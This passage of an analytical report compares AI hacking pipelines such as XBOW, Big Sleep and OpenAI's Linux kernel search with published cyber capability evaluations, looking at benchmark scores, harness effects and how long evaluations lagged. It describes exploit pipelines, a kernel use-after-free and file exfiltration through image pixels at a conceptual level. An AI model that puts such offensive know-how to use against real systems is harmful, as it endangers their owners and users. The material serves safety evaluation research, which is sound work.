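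The ranking depends on both the number and the importance of accepted reports, which suits a system that can test thousands of sites at once. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. He compared XBOW to researchers who report many small bugs rather than a few critical ones. HackerOne later separated companies from individuals in its rankings, partly because people had complained about comparing a funded company with single researchers. De Moor disputed the criticism that XBOW found only simple flaws. Ziegler has since described an attack in which XBOW took 48 steps to copy a private file out of a server by turning its contents into the pixels of an image.

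A scoring system built by XBOW picked the most promising targets. XBOW calls the findings fully automated, but staff helped interpret each programme's rules, and the company's security team reviewed each finding before submission, as HackerOne required for automated tools. The post doesn't give the number of findings the team rejected, so the system's own error rate could be higher than the record suggests. De Moor put the false positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the kind of flaw, and said the rewards had not yet covered the cost of running the system.

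Most of these figures come from XBOW, but one outside test supports its claim of few false alarms. *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, by Carettoni and Trummer, reports on a test in April 2026, in which the security firm Doyensec ran XBOW's commercial product on two randomly chosen open-source applications. Of the product's 32 findings, 31 were real, though Doyensec lowered the severity of nine of these and raised one. Aikido, a competitor of XBOW, paid Doyensec, so Doyensec had no obvious reason to flatter XBOW. Two applications are a small sample, and XBOW had their source code. Doyensec also could not tell whether anyone at XBOW had edited the reports before delivery.

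### GPT-5 in two settings

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) quotes OpenAI's published cybersecurity results for the model. GPT-5 did about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3, or slightly worse, on capture-the-flag challenges, which resemble XBOW's 104 tasks but also cover other kinds of hacking. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it could not complete even the easy scenarios without help. OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below its threshold for high cyber risk.

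XBOW got very different results when it put GPT-5 into its own system. It kept the agent, tools and benchmark the same and changed the model that chose the actions. Previously, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had alternated in that role.

| | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median number of actions to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
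| False positives in tests for file reading | 18% | 0% |
| Share of the other set-up's findings that it found in one run | 23% | 70% |

XBOW also repeated a run on live HackerOne targets that it had demonstrated the week before. With GPT-5, it broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The "doubling" in the title refers to results such as this one. On the benchmark, the success rate rose by a factor of about 1.4, although the share of flaws missed fell by more than half, from 45% to 21%. XBOW's validator also wrongly accepted some cross-site scripting cases that GPT-5 produced.

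De Moor and Ziegler conclude that XBOW's platform brought out an ability in GPT-5 that OpenAI's tests had missed. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it compares two sets of models in the same system. To measure what the system added, XBOW would also have had to run GPT-5 with ordinary tools on the same tasks. OpenAI used different tasks and a different harness, so nobody can tell from the results whether the tasks or the harness made GPT-5 look so much weaker in OpenAI's tests.

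The better evidence for XBOW's interpretation is its experience with o3. Although o3 and GPT-5 scored about equally on OpenAI's tests, de Moor and Ziegler got little benefit from o3 in XBOW's system, where GPT-5 was the best model they had tried. Something about XBOW's system or its tasks revealed a difference that OpenAI's tests did not detect. De Moor and Ziegler give no score for o3, so the size of the difference is unknown.

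The run by Dhakal and colleagues comes closest to the missing comparison. Their plain coding agent with GPT-5 solved about two thirds of XBOW's original 104 tasks, so GPT-5 could exploit many web flaws without XBOW's tools or coordinator. But those tasks are easier than the ones in XBOW's GPT-5 experiment. XBOW had stopped relying on the original set because its agent solved too many of the tasks, and had switched to harder cases from open-source projects.

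GPT-5's results also varied in other settings. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered it in live capture-the-flag contests, and in one of that year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI later scored GPT-5 at only 27% on such challenges. The two results don't contradict each other, because the challenges were different, but they show that a single score is a poor guide to what a model can do elsewhere.

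Some details of XBOW's experiment may also have favoured GPT-5. Kellogg (2025), describing XBOW's chart of results, quotes a note that GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting. XBOW also limited each agent to a fixed number of actions, and GPT-5 was unusually good at fitting long sequences of commands into one action. The gain might have been smaller if XBOW had limited cost or the amount of text instead.

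### Two models in one agent

The pair of models that GPT-5 replaced came from an experiment XBOW ran in spring 2025. XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* describes an agent that picks one of two models at random each time it needs an action. The models share one conversation, and each receives the other's messages as if it had written them. The agent makes the same number of model calls as it would with a single model.

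The idea was that a hard task might need several insights, some of which come more easily to one model and some to the other. Two separate agents can't combine them, because each has to solve the whole task alone. XBOW therefore compared pairs of agents and counted a task as solved if either agent in the pair succeeded:

| First agent | Second agent | Tasks solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 46.4% |
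| Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4 | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 | 57.2% |
| Alternating | Alternating | 68.8% |

Running Sonnet and Gemini separately was no better than running Sonnet twice. Alternating between them within each agent raised the solve rate by about 11 percentage points, to a score that no test of either model alone would have produced. Because the models and most of the harness stayed the same, this is much clearer evidence than the GPT-5 experiment that how a system uses its models can matter.

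The alternating agents still shared weaknesses. A single agent solved 55% of the tasks and two solved 68.8%, but two would have solved 80% if their failures had been independent and every task equally hard.

The gain also depended on which models XBOW combined, and the best results came from models that succeeded on different tasks. Pairing two models from the same company, such as Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, only matched their average score, and a much weaker partner could lower the score. SWE-bench (2025) found a similar but less general effect on programming tasks. Alternating between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 solved more tasks than either model alone, but combinations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was part of XBOW's most successful pairing, brought no particular improvement.

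### Tests of newer models in 2026

XBOW's later tests show how much a small rule in the harness can affect a model's score. In *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (2026), Ziegler reports that Claude Opus 4.7 at first looked worse than earlier models because it found fewer flaws within a fixed number of actions. It did less in each action than Opus 4.6, which wrote long scripts that tried several things at once. When Ziegler compared the models by the amount of text they processed, Opus 4.7 did better.

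Newer models also brought large gains within XBOW's system. In April, Ziegler (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5* that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known flaws in XBOW's benchmark, Opus 4.6 18% and GPT-5.5 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. XBOW added GPT-5.5 to its product in June (Ford, 2026, *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*).

The 40% miss rate for GPT-5 is nearly twice the 21% implied by XBOW's August 2025 test. Ziegler doesn't explain the difference. XBOW may have made the benchmark harder or changed how it ran the models, so scores from different posts can't safely be compared. The benchmark also contains only flaws that XBOW's system had already found, so it can show that a new model finds those flaws more reliably, but not that it finds flaws the system never could.

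*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), published in May, reported that Claude Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. If the benchmark was the same as in April, that result would match GPT-5.5's. With source code available, the reduction was 55%. Mythos Preview was especially good at reading code, but losing access to the live site hurt its results more than losing the source, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the source. A test limited to reading code would therefore have missed some of the attacks the model could carry out on a running site.

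Ziegler also compared the models at equal estimated cost. Mythos Preview was no longer the best, because a cheaper model could make more attempts for the same money. By August 2026, this applied to more models. In CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Ziegler said cheaper models could now overtake the leading ones given more time. Six months earlier, an openly available model would have got lost on a long task, however many attempts XBOW paid for.

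## What model evaluations reported at the same dates

XBOW's GPT-5 results came a week after OpenAI reported that the model had only modest hacking ability. To check whether the earlier pipelines were also ahead of evaluations, we need to compare their dates with those of the system cards or model cards that developers publish with new models and the tests run by the British and American governments' AI institutes.

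### Low scores in the months of the SQLite finds

On 6 August 2024, SQLite's developers fixed the bug that Atlantis had found. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported GPT-4o's results on 172 capture-the-flag tasks. The model had the hacking tools of Kali Linux, ten attempts at each task and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the tasks at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk as low.

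OpenAI noticed that GPT-4o often failed to change strategy when its first one didn't work, and sometimes filled its context by printing large files. Theori later described the context problem too, and avoided it by giving RoboDuck's agents narrower tools. The harness may therefore have caused some of GPT-4o's failures.

That summer, *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of smaller models, included scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model Big Sleep used to find the SQLite vulnerability. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 of 76 easy capture-the-flag tasks, 4 of 13 medium ones and none of 13 hard ones. On multiple-choice tests of recognising vulnerable code, it scored 60% on one test, 51% on a paired version of that test, and 58% and 56% on two others. Google described similar scores for its Gemma 2 model as close to chance.

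That October, Gemini 1.5 Pro found and confirmed a previously unknown flaw in SQLite. Google doesn't state which version of the model it had scored, so that version may have differed slightly from the one that found the flaw. Recognising a known flaw ought to be easier than finding an unknown one, so the multiple-choice tests were a poor guide to what the model could do with tools. In Big Sleep, it could run queries and see whether SQLite crashed, so it didn't have to rely on reading the code alone.

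The two government institutes published their first joint results soon afterwards, on 19 November 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that the model solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges set by the American institute and 36% of the tasks that the British institute rated at "apprentice" level. A month later, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported that o1 solved 45% of the public challenges and 36% of the apprentice tasks. Both models worked as agents with software tools. The institutes compared each model with its rivals but did not judge whether it was dangerous.

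### An alert from Google in 2025

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches those levels. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach a cyber alert threshold.

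The alert was for Cyber Uplift 1, the level at which a model can help enough with high-impact attacks to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76, 10 of 13 and 1 of 13 puzzles in the three sets used earlier to test Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also solved 4 of 12 hard challenges on a new "key skills" benchmark. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the fuller technical report that followed, gives a score of 6 out of 12.

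The simple harness prompted the model to plan and let it run Bash commands and Python scripts. Google made between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The benchmark was designed to measure reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden, but not finding new vulnerabilities. Outside testers hired by Google examined vulnerability discovery and exploitation in simulated networks. They judged Gemini 2.5 Pro a capable model for security work, but *Gemini 2.5* includes no scores from them.

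By November, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google allowed up to 200 attempts at some challenges this time. The model failed all 13 challenges in a new set that simulated complete multi-stage attacks. Google concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but still below the critical level.

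OpenAI judged its models against a cybersecurity threshold it calls "High". GPT-5 fell below it in August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that OpenAI's open models also fell below it, even after the company trained one specially on hacking challenges. In November, OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cybersecurity but not High, and expected models to cross the threshold soon. It gave the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, the same assessment.

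### The first model treated as High

GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the High threshold on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model can qualify either by carrying out complete attacks by itself on reasonably defended ("hardened") targets, or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities by itself.

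OpenAI used three tests to evaluate GPT-5.3-Codex. On professional-level puzzles, it estimated the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, and GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex. CVE-Bench uses known flaws in real web applications, and the models got no description of the flaw and no source code. The single-attempt success rate, averaged over three runs, was 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Cyber Range simulates attacks on whole networks. With 16 attempts at each of 15 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight.

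Nearly all the measured progress was therefore in network attacks. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, figure out how it worked and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI supplied the memory addresses they needed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to the system card, however, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, and treated it as High because it could not rule out that it had. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 72% of its challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, against 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Irregular ran the older models in a different harness, so the ranking may be unreliable.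 GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

Two months later, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its cyber ability. The cyber chapter of its system card contains no formal verdict on whether the model crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave the model one attempt at each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, and it reproduced 83% of the flaws, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported that, in a harness, the model found zero-days in real software by itself and could often turn them into working attacks.

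A new Anthropic test measured attacks more directly. Each model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and had to build a working attack on the browser's JavaScript engine, which ran without the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. According to *Firefox 147*, which transcribes the charts in the card, Mythos Preview had at least partial success in 84% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 15.2%. But nearly every successful run relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview gained full control in only 4.4% of attempts.

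The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May and completed AISI's second simulation.

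### The dates side by side

| Date | Pipeline milestone | Model evaluation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Atlantis finds an unknown SQLite bug; XBOW solves 85% of 104 web tasks | GPT-4o: 19%, 0% and 1% of puzzles at three levels (10 attempts) | Low risk |
| Summer 2024 | | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 62/76, 4/13 and 0/13 puzzles; near chance at recognising flaws | None |
| September–October 2024 | OSS-Fuzz reports an OpenSSL flaw; Big Sleep finds an SQLite flaw | | |
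| November 2024 | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded): 32.5% of public puzzles | None |
| December 2024 | | o1: 45% of public puzzles | None |
| May 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4/12 hard challenges (10–50 attempts) | Alert, but below critical level |
| June–August 2025 | XBOW leads HackerOne's US ranking; DARPA announces that its finalists found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones | GPT-5: no simulated network attack completed without help | Below High |
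| November 2025 | | Gemini 3 Pro: 11/12 hard challenges, 0/13 full attacks (10–200 attempts) | Alert, but below critical level |
| February 2026 | | GPT-5.3-Codex: 90% on CVE-Bench (single attempts), 12/15 network attacks (16 attempts) | Treated as High |
| April 2026 | | Mythos Preview: 83% on CyberGym (1 attempt), 3/10 full network attacks | Restricted release |

### Three ways to measure the lead

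Let *P* be the date a pipeline reached a milestone, and *E* the date of the first published evaluation that reported the matching result for a model. The lead time is *E* − *P*, which is positive if the evaluation came after the milestone. It depends heavily on which results count as matching.

One option is to compare zero-days with zero-days. Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw in October 2024. The nearest benchmark equivalent is CyberGym, in which Wang and colleagues ran agents on real projects without hints and found 25 zero-days. That study first appeared in June 2025, which gives a lead of eight months, or more if the zero-day results came in a later version. Among the developers' documents, the Mythos Preview card of April 2026 clearly reports the ability, which gives a lead of 18 months. This is an upper limit because Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox. Counting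 from Atlantis's bug in August 2024 adds two months to each figure.

The lead is about as long for attacks on web applications. XBOW solved 85% of its tasks in August 2024, and OpenAI reported 90% on CVE-Bench 18 months later. The tasks differed, though, and OpenAI's were based on flaws in real applications, so they may well have been harder.

Gemini 1.5 Pro found the SQLite flaw when running in Big Sleep, but the same model scored near chance at recognising flaws in Google's published safety tests. By the time Google reported its first cyber alert, it was testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. If nobody corrected the older model's scores, there is no date when evaluations of that model caught up with the pipeline. Either the evaluation was wrong about this ability or it measured something else.

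In June 2024, however, Google had published another evaluation of Gemini 1.5 Pro, in which Glazunov and Brand reported that the model in Naptime scored 0.99 on buffer overflow tests over 20 tries. Those tests used small programs, and SQLite is a large real one, but finding a triggering input by trial and error takes much the same ability in both. If Naptime counts as a model evaluation, it showed that part of the ability four months before the SQLite find.

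GPT-5 is a clearer case. XBOW reported strong results with it in August 2025. In November, Reworr and colleagues published an outside evaluation in which GPT-5 solved hard contest puzzles, typically in 20 to 40 minutes. The puzzles were new, so the model could not have memorised the answers. XBOW's report showed that GPT-5 was generally good at hacking about three months before this evaluation did, although contest puzzles and XBOW's targets are different tests.

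The third option is to ask when a pipeline met the threshold definition that OpenAI later applied to a model. Big Sleep found a flaw in 2024 but did not publish a working attack, so it did not qualify. The systems in DARPA's final proved flaws with inputs that caused crashes, which also falls short of exploitation. XBOW comes closest, because by June 2025 it was finding and exploiting flaws on live websites, including a previously unknown one in a Palo Alto Networks product. If those flaws were "operationally relevant", XBOW met the definition about eight months before OpenAI's verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI considers web flaws of limited relevance compared with flaws in operating systems, and on that reading none of these pipelines had met the definition.

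| Match | Pipeline result | Matching evaluation | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability | Big Sleep, October 2024 | CyberGym, June 2025 or later | at least 8 months |
| Same ability | Big Sleep, October 2024 | Mythos Preview card, April 2026 | at most 18 months |
| Same model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Big Sleep, October 2024 | Naptime's benchmark results, June 2024 | −4 months |
| Same model (GPT-5) | XBOW, August 2025 | Reworr and colleagues, November 2025 | 3 months |
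| Same wording | XBOW, June 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex card, February 2026 | 8 months or none |

These figures could all shrink. In 2025, Heelan used o3, without any tools, to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. This was one researcher's experiment rather than an ongoing test, but any evaluator could have done the same.

### Why the evaluations reported less

The most important reason for the delay is that evaluators mostly set contest puzzles. Google had used them since its first Gemini models, and *Gemini* (2023) reports that those models could solve entry-level challenges but struggled with longer exploration. These capture-the-flag tasks are small and guaranteed to have a solution, but the solver often needs to chain several tricks together. SQLite, by contrast, has an enormous amount of code that may contain no flaw, but a search needs to find only one moderately simple mistake. A model could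 be bad at clever puzzles and still find that mistake if it had good tools and enough time. Developers have since changed their tests. By the time of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic considered CyberGym and work on real code more informative than puzzles. A later Anthropic card lists ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a test based on OSS-Fuzz among its cyber evaluations, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost all of them.

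Small budgets probably also limited what the evaluations found. GPT-4o had 10 attempts of 30 rounds at each task, while XBOW sends hundreds of agents at one site and lets each take about 80 actions. If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts give it only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's published curves show that models kept making progress in its network simulation as it raised the token limit. But it ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only to 10 million tokens, and several newer models to 100 million, so the curves don't show how far the older models would have got with more.

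Budgets can't explain everything, however. Google gave some models up to 50 attempts and counted a single success as a pass, which is generous.

The effect of poor elicitation is harder to measure, but the government institutes' results hint at its size. In November 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three comparison models all scored 36% or lower on the British apprentice tasks. In December, one of those four models scored 46% on what appears to be the same set. The institutes warned that small differences could be noise. They had also adapted their agents to help the version of o1 they tested in December recover from errors, because it had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. If they used the adapted agents for the other models too, that could account for some of the difference.

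Google DeepMind says in its framework that it tries to give models suitable scaffolding when it tests them, but the harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro had only a shell and Python. It lacked the code browser and dedicated debugging tool that Big Sleep's predecessor had in 2024. The model could have started a debugger from the shell if one was installed. A strong model might not need the special tools, though a weaker one, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, probably did.

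The lack of an execution check is only a partial explanation, because it affected the multiple-choice tests, where the model had to decide whether code was vulnerable without running anything. Capture-the-flag tasks have a built-in check, which is whether the model retrieves the flag, and the model can usually try its ideas on the target first.

Late publication also explains very little of the pipelines' lead, which was eight months or more. The institutes published their results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release, and those on o1 after 13 days. Google's model card with the cyber alert came at most about six weeks after the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the pipelines' results were published late too.

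### Whether the evaluations were late at all

Developers could reasonably reply that their thresholds concern severe harm, and that they had never promised to report the first zero-day. OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused such harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven steps. A new flaw helps an attacker with only some of these steps.

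If a threshold strictly requires complete attacks on hardened targets, no evaluation discussed here was late. Big Sleep's SQLite crash, which had no published exploit and no target organisation, fell far short of such a threshold, and Atlantis's bug came no closer. Both finds were compatible with OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o as low risk, and if Google had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on SQLite, it would still have been right to place the model below its critical level. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so even in April 2026 it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

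This is a good defence of the verdicts, but not of the scores. When a safety report puts a model near chance at recognising vulnerable code, readers form an impression of what the model can do, regardless of the official threshold. Anyone who used the 2024 scores to predict when language models would start finding real zero-days would have predicted too late a date.

OpenAI's definition also weakens the defence. Its second route to High, automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant vulnerabilities, doesn't require attacks on whole networks. But OpenAI treats strong results on all three of its tests, including Cyber Range, as necessary. A system that was excellent at finding and exploiting flaws but very poor at moving through a network could meet the definition and fail the evaluation. OpenAI would answer that past attackers had needed all three skills by either route. That may be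 true of people working alone or in teams, but an attacker who already knows how to move through networks might need a machine only to find and exploit flaws.

The evaluations did worse at early warning than at deciding whether a model had become dangerous. A warning system should detect the component skills before someone combines them. Google's alert threshold came closest to this, and it was reached in spring 2025, before DARPA's final and before XBOW led HackerOne's US ranking. However, the alert reflected Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement at reconnaissance, tools and concealment, not a measurement of its ability to find new flaws. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to its framework. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and safeguards before a risk reaches the critical level. A tracked level for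 vulnerability discovery would have suited the events of 2024 much better than a threshold for severe harm.

Pipelines led evaluations by roughly 8 to 18 months in finding unknown flaws in real software. Since Big Sleep was one model with a few tools, this was mostly a lead over the tests that evaluators had chosen to run, and they could have closed much of the gap by trying real code sooner. The evidence doesn't support the claim that pipelines crossed a danger threshold well before evaluators noticed, except perhaps for XBOW's eight-month lead.

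An eight-month delay also leaves an evaluation further out of date than it used to. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over eight months, those abilities would double at the older rate and more than triple at the newer one. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the newer trend.

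## How much came from the model and how much from the system around it

The 2024 evaluations lagged behind the pipelines partly because evaluators gave their models fewer tools and smaller budgets. Measuring how much the tools contributed requires holding the model fixed while changing the harness, and then doing the reverse.

Google's Naptime tests varied both the model and the harness, and they show why the gain can't be simply divided between the two. Over 20 tries, the harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow score from 0.20 to 1.00, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 0.19 to 0.21. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo added 0.01 without Naptime and 0.79 with it. Together, the two changes added 0.81, and nearly all of that gain would be attributed to whichever change was made second. A claim that 70% of such a result "came from the model" therefore has no clear meaning, though it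 still makes sense to ask how much improving either the model or the harness adds while the other is held fixed.

### The same model in different harnesses

The harnesses used in early evaluations could be much improved. InterCode-CTF is a set of hacking puzzles at roughly high-school level. In early 2024, Google researchers reported that a Gemini model had solved 29% of them, and another group's agent later solved 72%. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, then reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). Its agent had ordinary tools, instructions to plan before acting, and several attempts at each puzzle. It solved many of them in one or two turns. Palisade also used newer models than Google had, so the harness doesn't account for the whole rise.

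In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve an agent on the same benchmark with little computing power. They tried more attempts, longer runs, letting the agent revise its own prompts and workflow, and training the model further on its own successes. The last of these changes the model itself. With the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres, they improved the score by more than 40%, so an agent that began at 50% would end above 70%. The agent needed no outside help, because it could use a puzzle's flag to check whether it had succeeded. An attacker could make improvements like these after the developer has tested and released the model.

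By 2026, companies were comparing whole pipelines. Okta, which makes login software, ran four pipelines on hundreds of its own code repositories, testing each pipeline with both GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview and Mythos Preview. Guillardoy and Nickels describe two of the four in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*. One goes through eight steps in order and returns up to three times to code it has not covered. The other runs two scanners in parallel, passes their results through a series of analysis steps, and then divides the results among four loops that recheck them. Every step is a separate Codex or Claude Code session that receives only selected files from the previous step.

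Okta found that different sequences of steps tended to find different types of vulnerability. This is an effect of the harness, but Guillardoy and Nickels give no counts, so its size is unknown. They also don't report whether any of the four sequences did better than a single agent with a plain prompt. Their best results came from pairing the agents with a person who knew the code. An agent would often report something that was not a vulnerability, and the expert would investigate further and find one that was. The models also regularly overrated the importance of their findings, for example by assuming that code was exposed to the internet when it wasn't. A stronger model would not necessarily fix this, because exposure depends on how a company sets up its software, which the code may not show.

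There is also some evidence that elaborate designs are unnecessary. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which are faults where a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, usually without crashing. The simplest methods worked best, although one might have expected elaborate designs to help most with logic bugs, since no sanitizer can confirm them.

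Most of the measured gains came from giving a model tools and repeated attempts. Making a simple agent more complicated has brought smaller gains, or gains that nobody has measured. The clearest exception is XBOW's method of alternating two models inside one agent, which raised its solve rate by about 11 percentage points.

### Different models in the same harness

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in November 2026 is the largest published comparison of models inside one pipeline. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) outlines the pipeline's stages. Scout agents choose parts of the kernel worth auditing, and analyst agents search them for suspicious logic. Triage agents start isolated virtual machines to prove that a bug is real. Exploit agents then try to build an attack that works against modern defences such as KASLR, which places the kernel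 at a random position in memory so that attackers don't know what they are overwriting.

The pipeline used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work. It reproduced 1,724 flaws and, for 948 of them (55%), built working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI reports $1.2 million in model costs, or about $700 per reproduced flaw. The attacks included at least ten previously unknown techniques, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

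Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 flaws using the same harness. Changing the model therefore multiplied the result by 5.7. Modest improvements at each stage could produce this difference, because a flaw counts only if the model succeeds at every stage, so the improvements multiply. For example, a model that was 1.8 times as likely to succeed at each of three stages (finding a flaw, reproducing it and exploiting it) would produce 1.8³, or about 5.8, times as many attacks.

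The comparison also mixes general progress with special training. A test of finding flaws in web applications without their source code separates the two to some extent. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives OpenAI's scores as 40.3% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Special training improved the score by about a quarter, so general progress may account for more of the 5.7-fold gain on Linux than special training does. This is only a guess, because web flaws and kernel flaws are quite different.

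Because only the model changed, the Linux figures can't show how much the scouts, analysts and triage agents contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run GPT-6 Cyber on the same kernel with a plain harness and the same $1.2 million budget.

Anthropic's comparisons of Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview usefully separate easy results from hard ones. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz. They graded the worst crash a model could cause on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. They also counted each model's working attacks on Firefox 147's JavaScript engine.

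| Result | Older model | Newer model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the two lowest tiers | 250–275 (Opus 4.6) | 595 (Mythos Preview) | about 2.3 |
| Complete control of the program | 0 (Opus 4.6) | 10 (Mythos Preview) | – |
| Working attacks on Firefox's engine | 2 (Opus 4.6) | 181 (Mythos Preview) | about 90 |
| Linux flaws exploited | 166 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 948 (GPT-6 Cyber) | 5.7 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many ordinary crashes as Opus 4.6, but it built about 90 times as many working attacks on Firefox. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, so the true ratio for attacks could be far from 90. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes also relied on the same two bugs, so its 181 attacks are not 181 separate discoveries. Even so, the gap is much wider for attacks than for crashes. The ten complete takeovers, on fully patched programs, fit the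 same pattern.

A stronger model can miss issues that a weaker one finds. Echo, another company that has searched code with several models, ran three of them and got 446 findings. These came down to 121 separate issues, only one of which was found by all three models. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, because two runs of a single model can also produce different findings, as Ziegler of XBOW observed. To separate chance from differences in ability, one would need to run each model several times and compare the overlap between models with the overlap between runs of the same model.

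### Heelan's plain calls to o3

Heelan used about as little harness as possible when he found a Linux zero-day with o3 in 2025. His benchmark was a known, nontrivial flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server. During one kind of login, the server releases the memory that holds a user's record, on the assumption that nothing will use the record again or that a new one will replace it. To see that both assumptions can fail, the model had to work out how an attacker gets a session into the state that triggers the release, and then find a path through the code that never supplies a new record. o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Using the same prompt makes this a clean comparison of models, but with such small numbers the gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.7 could be due to chance.

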